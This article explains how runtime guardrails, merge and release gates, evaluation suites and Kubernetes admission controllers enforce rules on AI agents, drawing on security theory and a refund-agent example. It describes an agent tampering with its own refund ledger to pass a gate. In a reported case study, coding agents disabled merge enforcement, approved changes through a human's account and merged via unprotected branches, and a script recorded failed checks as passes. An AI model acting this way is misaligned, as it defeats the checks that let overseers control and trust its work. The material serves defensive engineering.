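# Runtime guardrails and admission controllers for AI systems in production

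## What an enforcement point is, and what it can decide in principle

Runtime guardrails and admission controllers are automatic checks that stand between a request and its execution. While an AI system is running, a guardrail checks what the model reads, what it writes or what it is about to do. An admission controller, in the now usual sense, is code that checks or changes a request to Kubernetes, a system for running software across a group of machines, before Kubernetes stores the result. Organisations that run AI systems in production combine the two with older checks on code and software releases. The theory behind all of these checks is much older than these AI systems. It begins with a 1972 study for the United States Air Force, and by the mid-2000s computer scientists had proved which rules such checks can and cannot enforce.

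### The refund agent and its four gates

An enforcement point is the place where a system holds a request until a verdict arrives, and then carries it out or stops it. Suppose a shop runs an AI agent, which is a language model connected to software that carries out the model's requests. Customers write to the agent about faulty goods, and it may refund up to 200 dollars per call and 500 dollars per customer per day. The model itself cannot move money. It writes a tool call, a structured request to run a function, such as a refund of 190 dollars to customer 4471, and ordinary software passes that request on to the payment service. The shop can put an enforcement point at this step because the software can hold the request before passing it on.

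The moment before payment is only the last of four at which the shop can put a gate.

| Gate | What waits there | A case that the gate should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Merge | A proposed change to the shop's code, settings or instructions to the model | An edit that turns the limit of 200 dollars into 2,000 |
| Release | A finished software package, before the shop publishes it | A package that contains a library with a known flaw |
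| Admission | A request to start the package on the shop's machines | A copy of the agent that did not come from the shop's own build |
| Action | A tool call from the running agent | A refund of 260 dollars |

Each gate has access to different information. A merge check has the text of the change, but the change hasn't reached any customers yet, so the check cannot add up what customer 4471 has received today. An action gate has the amount and the customer, but if it reads its limit from a settings file, it cannot detect that somebody changed the file without permission last Tuesday.

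### Deciding and enforcing

The component that applies the rules to a request can be in a different place from where the request waits. *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (1997), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, calls the place where the decision is made the policy decision point and the place where it takes effect the policy enforcement point. The draft is about deciding which programs can reserve network bandwidth. Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin (2000) published the later version under the same title.

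OASIS, a standards consortium, extended the split to access control in general with XACML, a language for access rules. ITU (2006), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, issued a technically equivalent recommendation, which divides access control into deciding whether to allow a request and enforcing that decision. When the refund agent makes a call, the enforcement point holds it and sends the decision point a description that gives the agent, action, order, amount and time. The decision point looks up the missing information, in this case how much the customer has already received today. It then applies the rules and returns its answer, and the enforcement point pays the refund or refuses it.

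In XACML, that answer has four possible values: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (no rule covers the request) and Indeterminate (the evaluation failed, for example because the ledger of past refunds did not respond). OASIS has kept all four in the draft model for version 4.0. The decision point can also attach obligations, which are duties for the enforcement point, such as writing a log entry. Products for AI systems more often use the verdicts allow, warn, deny and escalate to a person. Under either scheme, a refund is either paid or not, so the enforcement point needs a fixed response for when the answer is inconclusive or never arrives. A gate fails closed if it blocks the request when the check breaks or times out, and fails open if it lets the request through. If the ledger is down for an hour, a refund gate that fails closed turns away every honest customer during that time, while one that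 fails open cannot enforce a daily limit until the ledger is back.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) recommended denying any request that no rule permits, a principle they called fail-safe defaults. Following this principle, the shop lists the functions its agent may call, and the gate denies all others, including any added after the list was written.

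A working gate can still block a harmless action (a false positive) or let a forbidden one through (a false negative). *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) sets out two requirements that these errors violate. Soundness requires that everything observable from outside obey the policy, which a false negative breaches. Transparency requires that the mechanism preserve the meaning of every run that already obeyed the policy, which a false positive breaches. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a gate that refuses every refund is sound. The paper notes that a mechanism that doesn't have to be transparent can enforce any property, "but often not in a useful manner". A figure for blocked attacks is therefore of little use without a figure for legitimate customers blocked.

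### The reference monitor

The conditions that an enforcement point itself must meet come from Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, an expert panel's report to the Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and to write and run their own programs on it. Until then, protection had meant surrounding the machine with physical, procedural and communications security. These measures can't stop a user with legitimate access from writing a program to seize control of the operating system. Anderson proposed the reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any data, program or device against a list of what the user behind that program may do. The list is like a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as READ or WRITE in the cells.

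Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, to operate on every reference, and to be small enough that one can be sure its analysis and tests are complete. In the passage on certifying a design, he added that nobody must be able to circumvent it. This is a fourth condition if one distinguishes gaps in the system's own construction from bypasses that an adversary finds.

The refund agent shows what goes wrong without each of them. Suppose the shop's programmers put the check inside the refund function, and a year later a colleague adds a function for goodwill credits that pays through the same service but never calls the check. The gate still decides correctly on every request that reaches it, but requests for goodwill credits never do, even though nobody has attacked the system. Anderson also had a rule for deliberate exceptions. If designers suspend the mechanism for some group of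 programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves meet the conditions on tampering and size. The network standard by Yavatkar and colleagues allows such an exception for "trusted nodes", whose requests do not necessarily need a decision, so by Anderson's reasoning every trusted node is part of the gate and must meet the same conditions.

Even if the gate covers every function, an agent that can run commands may bypass it by contacting the payment service directly if the service's password is in a file that the agent's software can read. An agent can also tamper with the gate's data if it can write to the record of daily totals. If it resets a total of 380 dollars to zero, the gate applies its rule correctly to the false total and allows a request it would otherwise have refused.

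The condition on size is the one people most easily give up, but Anderson rated it as highly as the others, because without it no one can know whether the mechanism works correctly in all cases. He considered attacks by hired experts ("tiger teams") a poor substitute, because their results depend on who is on the team, and a team that finds nothing leaves the security of the system unknown. At the time, every known tiger team had succeeded in breaking in.

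Anderson's worked example was a commercial machine, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware had a bounds register, which did part of a reference monitor's job by confining each user's program to its own area of memory. For input and output, however, the program had to call on the operating system, most of which ran in a state that suspended the bounds check, so the check did not always operate. GCOS III did not qualify as a reference monitor either, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Anderson also took the number of successful penetrations as sufficient evidence that it could not resist tampering.

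The concept also assumes that the system has identified each user correctly, that the communication lines are secure and that the hardware works. It does not protect against the people who build the system, who could leave a trap door in the operating system or the compiler. To address this, Anderson called for security-cleared staff in a secure working environment. An organization that buys most of its software from outside suppliers cannot do that, and its nearest substitute is a set of checks that can block a merge or a release.

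### Which rules a monitor can enforce

An enforcement point that meets all of Anderson's conditions still cannot enforce every rule. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) proved a limit on what a mechanism can enforce if it watches the steps of a running program (the target) and halts it when its next step would violate the policy. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way, but compilers do not, because they analyse a program's text and can draw conclusions about all its possible runs.

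Schneider represented a run as a finite or infinite sequence of steps, σ, and a target as the set Π of its possible runs. A policy P is any yes-or-no test on such sets, which is a deliberately generous definition. A policy that a watch-and-halt monitor can enforce has to satisfy three constraints:

1. There is a test p on single runs such that P(Π) holds exactly when p(σ) holds for every σ in Π. The monitor has only the present run to go by, so the policy must judge runs one at a time.
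2. If p fails for a finite run τ, it fails for every continuation of τ. The target might stop at any moment, and the monitor cannot let a violation pass in the hope that later steps will repair it.
3. If p fails for a run σ, it fails for some finite beginning of σ. Otherwise the monitor would never reach the point of rejecting it.

Policies that satisfy all three are safety properties. Informally, a safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, where the bad thing can be identified from a finite part of the run and nothing later can undo it. Schneider's theorem is that no watch-and-halt mechanism can enforce a policy outside this class.

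The limit of 500 dollars a day is a safety property, because once the total reaches 570, no later step can undo the violation. The rule that every customer who returns a faulty kettle eventually gets a refund is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. However long a customer has waited, the refund may still come, so a monitor can't identify any finite run as a violation.

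Adding a fourteen-day deadline turns the rule into a safety property, but a monitor still cannot enforce it, because halting the agent does not stop the deadline from passing. Schneider made the same point with a policy that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. His theorem therefore holds in only one direction, since these monitors enforce only safety properties but cannot enforce all of them. Basin (2012) later refined Schneider's setting to overcome such limitations by separating the actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. Monitors can still enforce rules that depend on the history of access, such as the daily limit.

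The theorem implies that adding another monitor of this kind in series cannot break an existing monitor's safety rule, provided it doesn't alter that monitor's data or inputs. Monitors in series enforce the conjunction of their policies, and ruling out further runs never violates a safety property. An added monitor can still introduce false positives, however, and these accumulate.

### An automaton for the daily limit

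Schneider also gave a notation for the enforceable rules, called the security automaton. It consists of a set of states, one or more initial states, a set of input symbols (the steps of the target) and a transition function that assigns to each state and input the states that may follow. Before the target takes a step, the monitor feeds that step to the automaton. If there is a transition for it from the current state, the automaton follows it and the target takes the step; otherwise, the monitor halts the target.

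For the refund agent and one customer, let the state *s* be the number of dollars refunded today, with 0 at the start. Schneider's guarded commands, in which the condition on the left triggers the update on the right, give the whole rule in three lines:

```
refund(a)  and  s + a ≤ 500   →   s := s + a
new day                       →   s := 0
any other step                →   s stays as it is
```

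With amounts in whole dollars there are 501 states. This is the part of the diagram that three refunds of 190 dollars pass through:

```
start
  |
  v     refund 190        refund 190        refund 190
[ 0 ] -----------> [190] -----------> [380] -----------> no transition: deny
  ^                  |                  |
  +------------------+------------------+
                  new day
```

The third request would bring the total to 570, and from state 380 no transition exists for it.

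Now replace the automaton with the rule "allow any refund of up to 200 dollars". Each of the three 190-dollar calls passes, and the customer leaves with 570 dollars, 70 more than the shop permits in a day. A rule that considers only the present call is an automaton with a single state, so it always gives the same answer to the same input and cannot refuse the third refund without refusing the first. Lowering the limit per call does not help. With a limit of 50 dollars, the eleventh 50-dollar refund brings the total to 550. Repeated refunds of any amount above zero eventually exceed the daily limit, so the only rule without memory that enforces it is one that refuses all refunds.

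So the gate needs a memory that spans the whole day. Tool-call rules that draw on a session's history, in use since 2025, would still miss three payments of 190 dollars made in separate conversations. The target must not be able to write to this memory, which is Anderson's condition on tampering again. Schneider's automaton reads one symbol at a time, but a busy shop handles many calls at once. If the total stands at 190 and two calls for 190 arrive together, each check may compute 380 and approve, and the shop has again paid 570. To prevent this, the gate must read and update the total as one indivisible operation.

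Schneider stressed the link between an automaton's symbols and the actions they represent. His simplest automaton forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. It works only if the symbol for sending covers every way of sending a message, including ways "buried deep within the bowels of the target". For the shop, the symbol *refund* must also cover store credit, gift cards and cancelled invoices. A customer with two accounts has two totals, and each can comply with the rule even if their sum does not.

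### Monitors that hold back or add actions

Gates for AI agents seldom halt the whole program. They refuse one call, return an error to the model and let it continue. After a gate refuses the third request for 190 dollars, the model might well issue a call for 120 instead, which passes because it brings the total to exactly 500. Schneider considered monitors that notify the target in this way and found that notification does not enlarge the class of enforceable policies. Ligatti and colleagues went further and treated the monitor as an editor of the stream of actions. They distinguished truncation automata, which can only halt the target; suppression automata, which can also drop single actions; insertion automata, which can halt the target or add actions; and edit automata, which can do all of this.

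Whether the added powers let a monitor enforce more rules depends on how strictly transparency is defined. Under the strict definition, the monitor must pass on each action of a run that obeys the rule before it processes the next. If the target might produce any sequence of actions, all four kinds of automaton then enforce exactly the safety properties. This is because, when a rule is not a safety property, some illegal beginning has a legal continuation. The monitor must alter the illegal beginning, so it can no longer pass on the legal continuation unchanged.

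On the looser reading, where the output only has to be equivalent to the input, Ligatti and colleagues proved that an edit automaton can enforce any property on runs that end. It can hold back every action until the sequence so far obeys the rule, then release them all. In their example, a market requires whoever takes *n* apples to pay for *n* apples, in either order. An edit automaton holds back a payment until the apples are taken, then emits both actions together. A monitor that can only suppress actions has no reliable choice when somebody takes apples before paying, because it must drop the action or pass it on before it is clear whether payment will follow.

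Two years later, *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, by Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, extended the analysis to programs that may run forever. It defines a renewal property as one where an infinite run is legal exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are legal. The edit automaton can enforce such properties if it can compute whether a finite run is legal and if doing nothing is legal. Every safety property is a renewal property. So is the rule that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit, which no watch-and-halt monitor can enforce. The rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens is not a renewal property once there are two resources, because a program can obey it by closing each in turn while always keeping at least one open.

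All of this depends on the monitor's ability to feign an action, that is, to suppress it while letting the target carry on as if it had taken place. Ligatti and colleagues give a case where this fails. A monitor cannot feign sending an email, wait for the target to receive the reply, and then decide that the email should never have gone out. Suppression works for a refund as long as the shop can queue it for an hour and tell the model that it is pending. But if the agent needs the payment service's confirmation number for its next step, the gate has to decide immediately. The 2003 paper recommends the strict reading for interactive programs in which an action must return a value before the program continues. Many tool calls are of that type, so Schneider's limit still applies to them.

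The strict result assumed a target that could do anything. Monitors can enforce more if an earlier check has narrowed the set of possible runs. In one example from Ligatti and colleagues, a tool has inserted a command to close all resources at every exit of a program. A monitor may then let a resource stay open, because every run will close it before exiting. A merge gate that admits only code with such a guarantee would let the action gate do the same.

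### Information flow and intent

Confidentiality is hard to enforce for a different reason, which no amount of memory can fix. Suppose the shop's files may contain a private note that a customer has threatened to sue, and the shop forbids the agent to reveal anything about such notes. The agent refunds 200 dollars if the note exists and 100 if it doesn't. Each refund is within the limits and each message is harmless, but anyone who knows the pattern can tell from the amount whether the note exists. To detect the leak, a monitor would have to compare what the agent did with what it would have done if the files had been different, but it has a record only of what the agent did.

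In Schneider's terms, information flow fails the first of the three constraints because it is a policy on sets of runs, and no test on single runs can express it. He shows this by noting that the set of all conceivable runs leaks nothing, because it pairs every value of one variable with every value of another. If some runs are removed, the two variables may be correlated in the rest. A gate removes runs, so it can itself create a leak. For example, one member of a household can learn from the refusal "daily limit reached" that another has been asking for refunds. Monitors that purport to stop information flow enforce a stricter rule that is sufficient to prevent it, such as a ban on sending anything after reading a file. This causes false positives, since most messages sent after reading a file give nothing away.

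Monitors cannot enforce rules about intent for a simpler reason, which is that they cannot observe it. The request to refund 190 dollars to customer 4471 is the same string of symbols whether the kettle arrived broken, the customer is lying, or an attacker planted instructions in a message the model read. Ligatti and colleagues note that their monitors cannot enforce policies that depend on facts hidden from the monitor, and intent is such a fact. If two runs produce the same sequence of inputs and differ only in intent, a deterministic automaton returns the same verdict on both. If the shop would want to pay in one case and refuse in the other, the verdict is a false positive or a false negative in one of them, and no rewriting of the rule over the same inputs can change this.

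The shop can distinguish some honest customers from some dishonest ones by adding inputs, such as a photograph of the kettle, the courier's delivery record or the messages that came before the call, because these add facts to the sequence. But a dishonest customer can also send a photograph, and somebody or something still has to interpret the inputs as evidence about the purpose.

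## Gates on code changes and release pipelines, from the 2010s

Gates on the shop's code and releases run before any customer is involved, so they can take an hour and involve two people and hundreds of trials, whereas an action gate must return a decision while a customer waits. Software teams made such code and release gates routine for ordinary code during the 2010s. They now use the same gates for the files that define an AI agent: the prompt (the standing instructions to the model), the list of tools the agent may call, and the limits on each tool.

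### How a platform blocks a change

The shop keeps these files in a repository, which stores every version, and builds its product from a branch usually called main. A developer makes changes on a separate branch and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge those changes into main. The platform that hosts the repository is the enforcement point.

GitHub's *About protected branches* describes how an administrator on GitHub, a widely used host, can make main a protected branch and attach conditions to it. The administrator can require approvals from a set number of people with write access, and approval from the "code owner" of any file that has one. The administrator can also require status checks, which are programs that run on the proposed change and report a result.

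Suppose a developer wants the refund agent to be more generous before Christmas. Her pull request rewrites a sentence of the prompt, raises the refund limit from 200 to 2,000 dollars and adds a tool called goodwill_credit. Opening the request starts the shop's pipeline, a series of automated jobs. Two of these jobs, a test of the tool list and a trial run of the agent, are required checks. Another developer approves the change, but the head of finance is the code owner of the tool list, so GitHub blocks the merge until he approves too. He objects to the new refund limit, and approves the change after she restores the old one.

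If she now pushes one more edit, his approval still counts by default, so she could put the 2,000 back after he has looked. To prevent this, the shop can dismiss approvals when the content changes, or require approval of the latest version from someone other than the last person who pushed.

Other defaults also leave gaps. A required check counts as passed if its status is successful, skipped or neutral, so a change may pass even though the job never ran. Anyone with write access can set the status of any check, unless an administrator has named the application that must report it. Most important, administrators and roles with permission to bypass the rules are exempt until the team chooses to apply the rules to them. By Anderson's reasoning about exceptions, the gate includes every person and program that can bypass the rules.

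### A rule for the tool list

The test of the tool list is an example of policy as code, in which a team writes rules in a machine-readable language, keeps them under version control, and tests and evaluates them automatically. Conftest applies such rules to configuration files. It uses Rego, the rule language of Open Policy Agent (OPA), a general-purpose policy engine. When Rushgrove (2020), an OPA maintainer, described Conftest, it already worked with several pipeline services, including GitHub's.

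The developer's original tool list might look like this:

```
tools:
  - name: refund
    max_per_call: 2000
  - name: goodwill_credit
```

A short rule catches the new limit:

```
package main

deny contains msg if {
  some tool in input.tools
  tool.name == "refund"
  tool.max_per_call > 200
  msg := sprintf("refund limit is %v, maximum is 200", [tool.max_per_call])
}
```

Conftest, the decision point, reads the file into `input` and looks for a tool that meets every condition between the braces. If it finds one, it adds the message to the set `deny`, prints a line beginning with FAIL and exits with code 1. The pipeline then marks the job as failed, and GitHub blocks the merge. A team can also write `warn` rules, but according to Conftest's *Options*, a warning alone doesn't produce a failing exit code unless the team turns that on.

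The rule misses two cases. If someone deletes the `max_per_call` line, the comparison has no value to test, so the rule's conditions do not hold and the file passes. The same thing happens in an example from Conftest, where a rule forbids unencrypted web traffic and a unit test confirms that a file with no protocol produces no violation. The shop therefore needs another rule that denies any refund tool without a limit. The original rule also misses `goodwill_credit` because it only checks tools named "refund". The remedy is again to deny by default, with the permitted tools listed in a data file.

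In Conftest's example for GitHub, the job fetches the repository's files and reads the rules from a directory in that repository. If the shop copies this arrangement, a pull request that raises the limit can also change 200 to 2,000 in the rule. The head of finance must therefore own the rules, the list of permitted tools, the file that defines the pipeline and the tool list itself.

### Four places to run the same rule

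The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts Kubernetes and OPA, published a comparison of the stages at which a team can check a configuration file. The CNCF post, from May 2026, sums them up as follows:

| Stage | Strength | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| While editing | Fastest feedback | The team cannot see it |
| Review of the pull request | Collaborative, with the context at hand | Often skipped or bypassed |
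| Pipeline | Centralised and auditable | Slow feedback |
| Admission to the cluster | Strongest enforcement | Latest possible feedback |

The post argues for more checks during review. A tool such as GuardOn runs in the reviewer's browser, finds Kubernetes configuration in the pull request and marks violations next to the lines that cause them. The post acknowledges that people can bypass such a check because it runs on their own machines, and that it cannot evaluate rules that depend on the cluster's state. It also claims that early users fixed "a meaningful share" of problems before merging, but gives no number.

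"Often skipped or bypassed" fairly describes a browser tool, which a reviewer can choose not to install, but only someone with bypass rights can skip an approval that GitHub requires. For the shop, a browser check may save a day of rework, but it adds nothing to what the pipeline enforces. The admission check is stronger than both the browser check and the required approval because it also covers configurations sent to the cluster without going through the repository.

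### The evaluation gate

None of these rules can determine whether the new sentence in the prompt is safe. "If a customer is upset, settle the matter at once" contains no number or tool name, yet it may lead the agent to refund people who have bought nothing. The shop has to run the agent to find out. An evaluation gate runs it on a suite of test cases and allows the release only if enough of them pass. In one case, a customer sends a receipt for a 190-dollar kettle, and the agent passes if it makes one refund call for 190 dollars. In another, an email contains a hidden instruction to refund a stranger, and the agent passes if it makes no call. After the gate, the pipeline can sign the finished package so that a later gate can verify its origin.

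Suppose the suite has 200 cases and the shop blocks any release with fewer than 186 passes. If each case passes independently with probability *p*, the number of passes follows a binomial distribution, and the gate blocks the release with probability

```
P(block) = Σ C(200, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(200 − k),   k = 0, 1, …, 185
```

An agent with a true pass rate of 95% passes 190 cases on average, with a standard deviation of 3.1. The gate blocks it 7.8% of the time although nothing is wrong with it. If the rate has fallen to 90%, so that the agent makes twice as many mistakes, the average is 180 and the standard deviation 4.2. The gate still releases that agent 9.3% of the time. Moving the threshold only exchanges one error for the other:

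| Passes required | Unchanged agent (95%) blocked | Worse agent (90%) released |
|---|---|---|
| 184 | 2.4% | 20.7% |
| 186 | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| 188 | 20.4% | 3.2% |

Smaller declines are harder to catch. With a threshold of 186, an agent that has fallen from 95% to 92% passes more than a third of the time.

A team that releases every week would see about four false alarms a year, and the natural response is to run the suite again. But reruns also help the worse agent, whose chance of release rises from 9% to 25% with up to three attempts. Requiring an agent to pass several separate scores causes more false alarms. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a release gate with five quality dimensions, all of which must meet their thresholds. If each had the 7.8% false-alarm rate above and the errors were independent, the gate would reject an unchanged agent a third of the time.

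One remedy is to add a third outcome between pass and fail. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, a narrow miss puts the release on hold for engineers to examine, and only a severe failure rejects it. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines a gate with the outcomes deploy, block and manual, and sends statistically inconclusive results to a person. This is the verdict "escalate" applied at an earlier gate, and it takes staff time whenever the evidence is weak.

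### Repeated runs and paired comparisons

The calculation assumes 200 independent cases, which many suites don't have. Suppose the shop wrote 20 situations and paraphrased each ten times, and the agent either handles all ten versions or fails all ten. The suite then has only 20 independent cases, and the same threshold blocks an unchanged agent 26% of the time and releases the worse one 39% of the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for standard errors that account for such clusters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines understate their standard errors by 40 to 60%.

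The same model can also give different answers to the same question. *evalci* (2026) notes that two evaluations of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Runs differ even when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, is set to zero. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) attributes this to rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers group requests.

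Running each case five times and averaging the results reduces the noise from the agent answering the same case differently. If that were the only source of uncertainty, five runs of 200 cases would bring both error rates under half a percent at the same 93% threshold. The extra runs don't help if the agent always gives the same answer to the same case, because the remaining uncertainty is about whether these 200 cases resemble what customers write.

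For rules that the agent must never break, every run should have to succeed, so the results should not be averaged. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* counts a case as passed only if all of its three to five runs succeed, and requires a 100% score on safety rules. If the agent obeys a planted instruction in one run out of five, a single run has a 20% chance of exposing the failure, and five runs have a 67% chance. The same standard would be too strict for ordinary quality checks, because an agent that succeeds in 95% of runs on every case would pass only 77% of cases with five runs each.

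Running the old and new versions on the same cases and looking at those where the results differ uses the data better than comparing the new version with a fixed score. Suppose the old version passes 190 of 200 cases and the new one passes 180. If a team treats these results as two unrelated samples, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time between equally good versions. But if the team pairs the results and finds that the new version fails 12 cases the old one passed and passes 2 the old one failed, the evidence of a decline is much stronger. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance only about 1.3% of the time. This advantage depends on the versions mostly failing the same cases. If they had failed entirely different ones, the split would be 20 to 10, with a probability of about 10%. Developers can also examine the 14 cases where the result changed.

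### Inputs outside the suite

An agent that passes all 200 cases can still fail in production. One with a 1.5% failure rate has a 5% chance of passing 200 cases in a row, so at 10,000 customer messages a month, the shop could not rule out 150 failures. This bound holds only if the cases are a random sample of future messages, and attackers choose messages unlike the ones the shop has tested. Two agents that give the same answers to all 200 cases get the same verdict, even if they would handle other messages differently.

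Anthropic had an ordinary product failure of this kind in April 2026, after it added a line to the prompt of its coding tool, Claude Code, to limit the length of answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that the change showed no regressions in the chosen evaluations during several weeks of internal testing. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, found a 3% drop in one and removed the line, four days after shipping it. It now plans to run a broad suite on every change to that prompt, and to release changes more gradually if they might reduce the model's performance.

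The same post-mortem describes a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn after a session had been idle for an hour. The bug got past several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by the company's own staff. It appeared only in resumed sessions, which the tests did not cover.

### Review when AI writes the changes

The people who review code changes before they are merged now have more to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had reached 2.09 times the early-2025 level, though that increase includes the effects of anything else that changed at the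 company. A more cautious estimate, which compares each developer's output before and after adopting AI and adjusts for company-wide trends, is 1.46 times.

Total volume grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Late in the period, the company began to allow some changes through with AI review and automatic approval.

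He and colleagues describe the merge and revert rates (a revert undoes an earlier change) as flat throughout, though a footnote shows that merges fell from 91% to 85%, so the share left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. Flat rates don't show that review still worked, because a reviewer who approves everything also produces a high and steady merge rate. He and colleagues make a similar point, that the gate has changed once review becomes lenient or automated. Reverts are better evidence because they come after the merge, but they miss defects that nobody notices or that developers repair with a new change. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, against 1.8-fold for pull requests in general, and without the company's issue tracker the researchers could not tell whether the bugs were old or new.

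The study is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality at one company that was unusually well prepared for AI. It does not measure how many bad changes review stopped, before or after. Measuring that would require submitting changes with known faults and counting how many got through.

Other evidence on the review of AI-written pull requests is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that, across 224 organisations, the human review rate was about 80% for other pull requests and typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI pull requests. The gap disappears when results are weighted by contributor, so it may depend more on which contributors use AI than on how reviewers treat AI pull requests. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. *Are We All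 Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examines 6,819 accepted pull requests from coding agents (AI agents that write software) and finds that 1,501, or 22%, had review comments and that developers accepted about three quarters of the pull requests without modifying them.

The automated checks seem to count for more. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from coding agents and found that most merged requests had few or no failed checks, while unmerged ones had more. This could happen because the checks worked as gates, but also because reviewers independently rejected the same weak changes that failed the tests.

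### Overrides and borrowed accounts

A required approval is supposed to show that another person agreed to the change. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) tests that assumption at Bashi AI, a London start-up where Manji is the technical lead. He ran many coding agents in parallel, mostly through his own GitHub account. The start-up began enforcing its rules without interruption on 3 October 2026. From then on, all 263 merges into main, excluding those by a dependency-updating bot, had a passing check and an approval from an account other than the author's. In 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one an agent had submitted through Manji's account. He had made the decision himself for some of these approvals and left it to the agent for others. He did not record which were which, and GitHub's record is the same for both.

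Manji also recomputed the gate's verdicts from GitHub's data. For each merge, his program looked for an approval and a successful check, both dated before the merge and for the exact version merged. Of the 332 non-bot merges since 28 September, 24 lacked one or the other. Agents had turned off enforcement for individual merges, a script had recorded failed checks as passes, and one agent had merged a chain of pull requests through unprotected branches in under a minute.

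That is 7%, but the figure comes from a three-person engineering team in less than three weeks and includes merges into branches that the rules did not cover, so it can't be used as an override rate for other companies. Override rates are hard to obtain because the evidence is in administrative logs rather than in the pull requests. Manji's GitHub plan did not give him programmatic access to the organisation's audit log, so he had to use the team's own change log and its agents' transcripts to work out when enforcement was off.

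Prompts have been a weak point even where a review process existed. In February 2025, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, found an instruction in its prompt to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI cofounder said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and admitted that someone had circumvented its code review process for prompts (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025). The company promised further checks and, according to VentureBeat, started to publish its prompts on GitHub. Publication lets outsiders notice a bad change, but only after it has taken effect.

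The shop's running agent has the same problem if it loads its prompt from a database that staff can edit, however strictly GitHub protects the main branch. Permission to change the gate needs as much care. Manji recommends keeping agents' credentials away from the controls that apply to them. At Bashi AI, the account his agents used could also administer branch protection.

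## Admission controllers in Kubernetes, since 2017

An admission gate checks software when it starts, so it also covers programs that never went through the organization's repository. Kubernetes stores a description of what should be running on a group of machines, called a cluster, and starts, moves or restarts programs until the cluster matches that description. AI services run on Kubernetes because it can share scarce graphics processors among many programs and replace copies that crash. The developers of Kubernetes (2026) said in their announcement of version 1.37 that the system was becoming the de facto standard for AI and machine-learning workloads.

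### The path of a request

Anyone who wants to change the stored description must send a request to one program, the API server. To start the refund agent, the shop's release pipeline sends it a manifest, a text file that describes the object to create. The object here is a pod, the smallest unit that Kubernetes runs. A pod holds one or more containers, which are isolated programs, each started from a packaged image. The request goes through six steps:

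1. **Authentication.** The API server establishes who sent the request, for example from a certificate.
2. **Authorisation.** It checks whether the sender may perform this operation on this type of object in this namespace (a named division of the cluster).
3. **Mutating admission.** Admission controllers may change the object, for instance by filling in a default share of processor time.
4. **Schema validation.** The API server checks that the object has the right fields and that their values are of the right type.
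5. **Validating admission.** Further controllers accept or reject the object but may not change it.
6. **Storage.** The API server writes the object to etcd, the cluster's database. Only then do other components choose a machine and start the containers.

According to the Kubernetes documentation, if any controller in either admission phase rejects a request, the whole request is rejected. Admission adds rules about an object's contents, which authorisation doesn't cover. For example, authorisation can determine whether a developer may create pods in the namespace `agents`, but not whether those pods may take control of the machine they run on.

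Validating controllers run last so that they check the object in its final form. This order can also make a rule useless. If an organization requires an owner label on every pod, and somebody installs a mutating controller that writes `owner: unknown` wherever the label is missing, every pod will pass the check, even when nobody has specified its owner.

Some controllers need to keep track of earlier requests, as the gate for the daily refund limit does. The built-in quota controller adds up the resources a namespace uses and rejects requests that would exceed its quota. A later controller may reject a request that the quota controller has already counted, so a separate process has to correct the count.

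### Webhooks and in-process policies

According to Kyverno's *Kubernetes Admission Controllers*, each built-in controller does one specific task and cannot be modified by users. In 2017, Kubernetes began to support webhooks, which let the API server send requests to an outside service that decides whether to admit them. In network access terminology, the API server is the enforcement point and the outside service is the decision point.

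Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* describes what the API server and an admission webhook send each other. The API server sends the operation, the sender's name and groups, the new object and, for an update, the old one. The webhook returns the request's identifier and the field `allowed`, which is true or false. It can add an error message or warnings, and a mutating webhook can also add a list of edits. The protocol has no response for referring a request to a person, and the API server waits no more than 30 seconds for a reply. A team that wants human approval must therefore deny the request and let the sender repeat it after someone approves.

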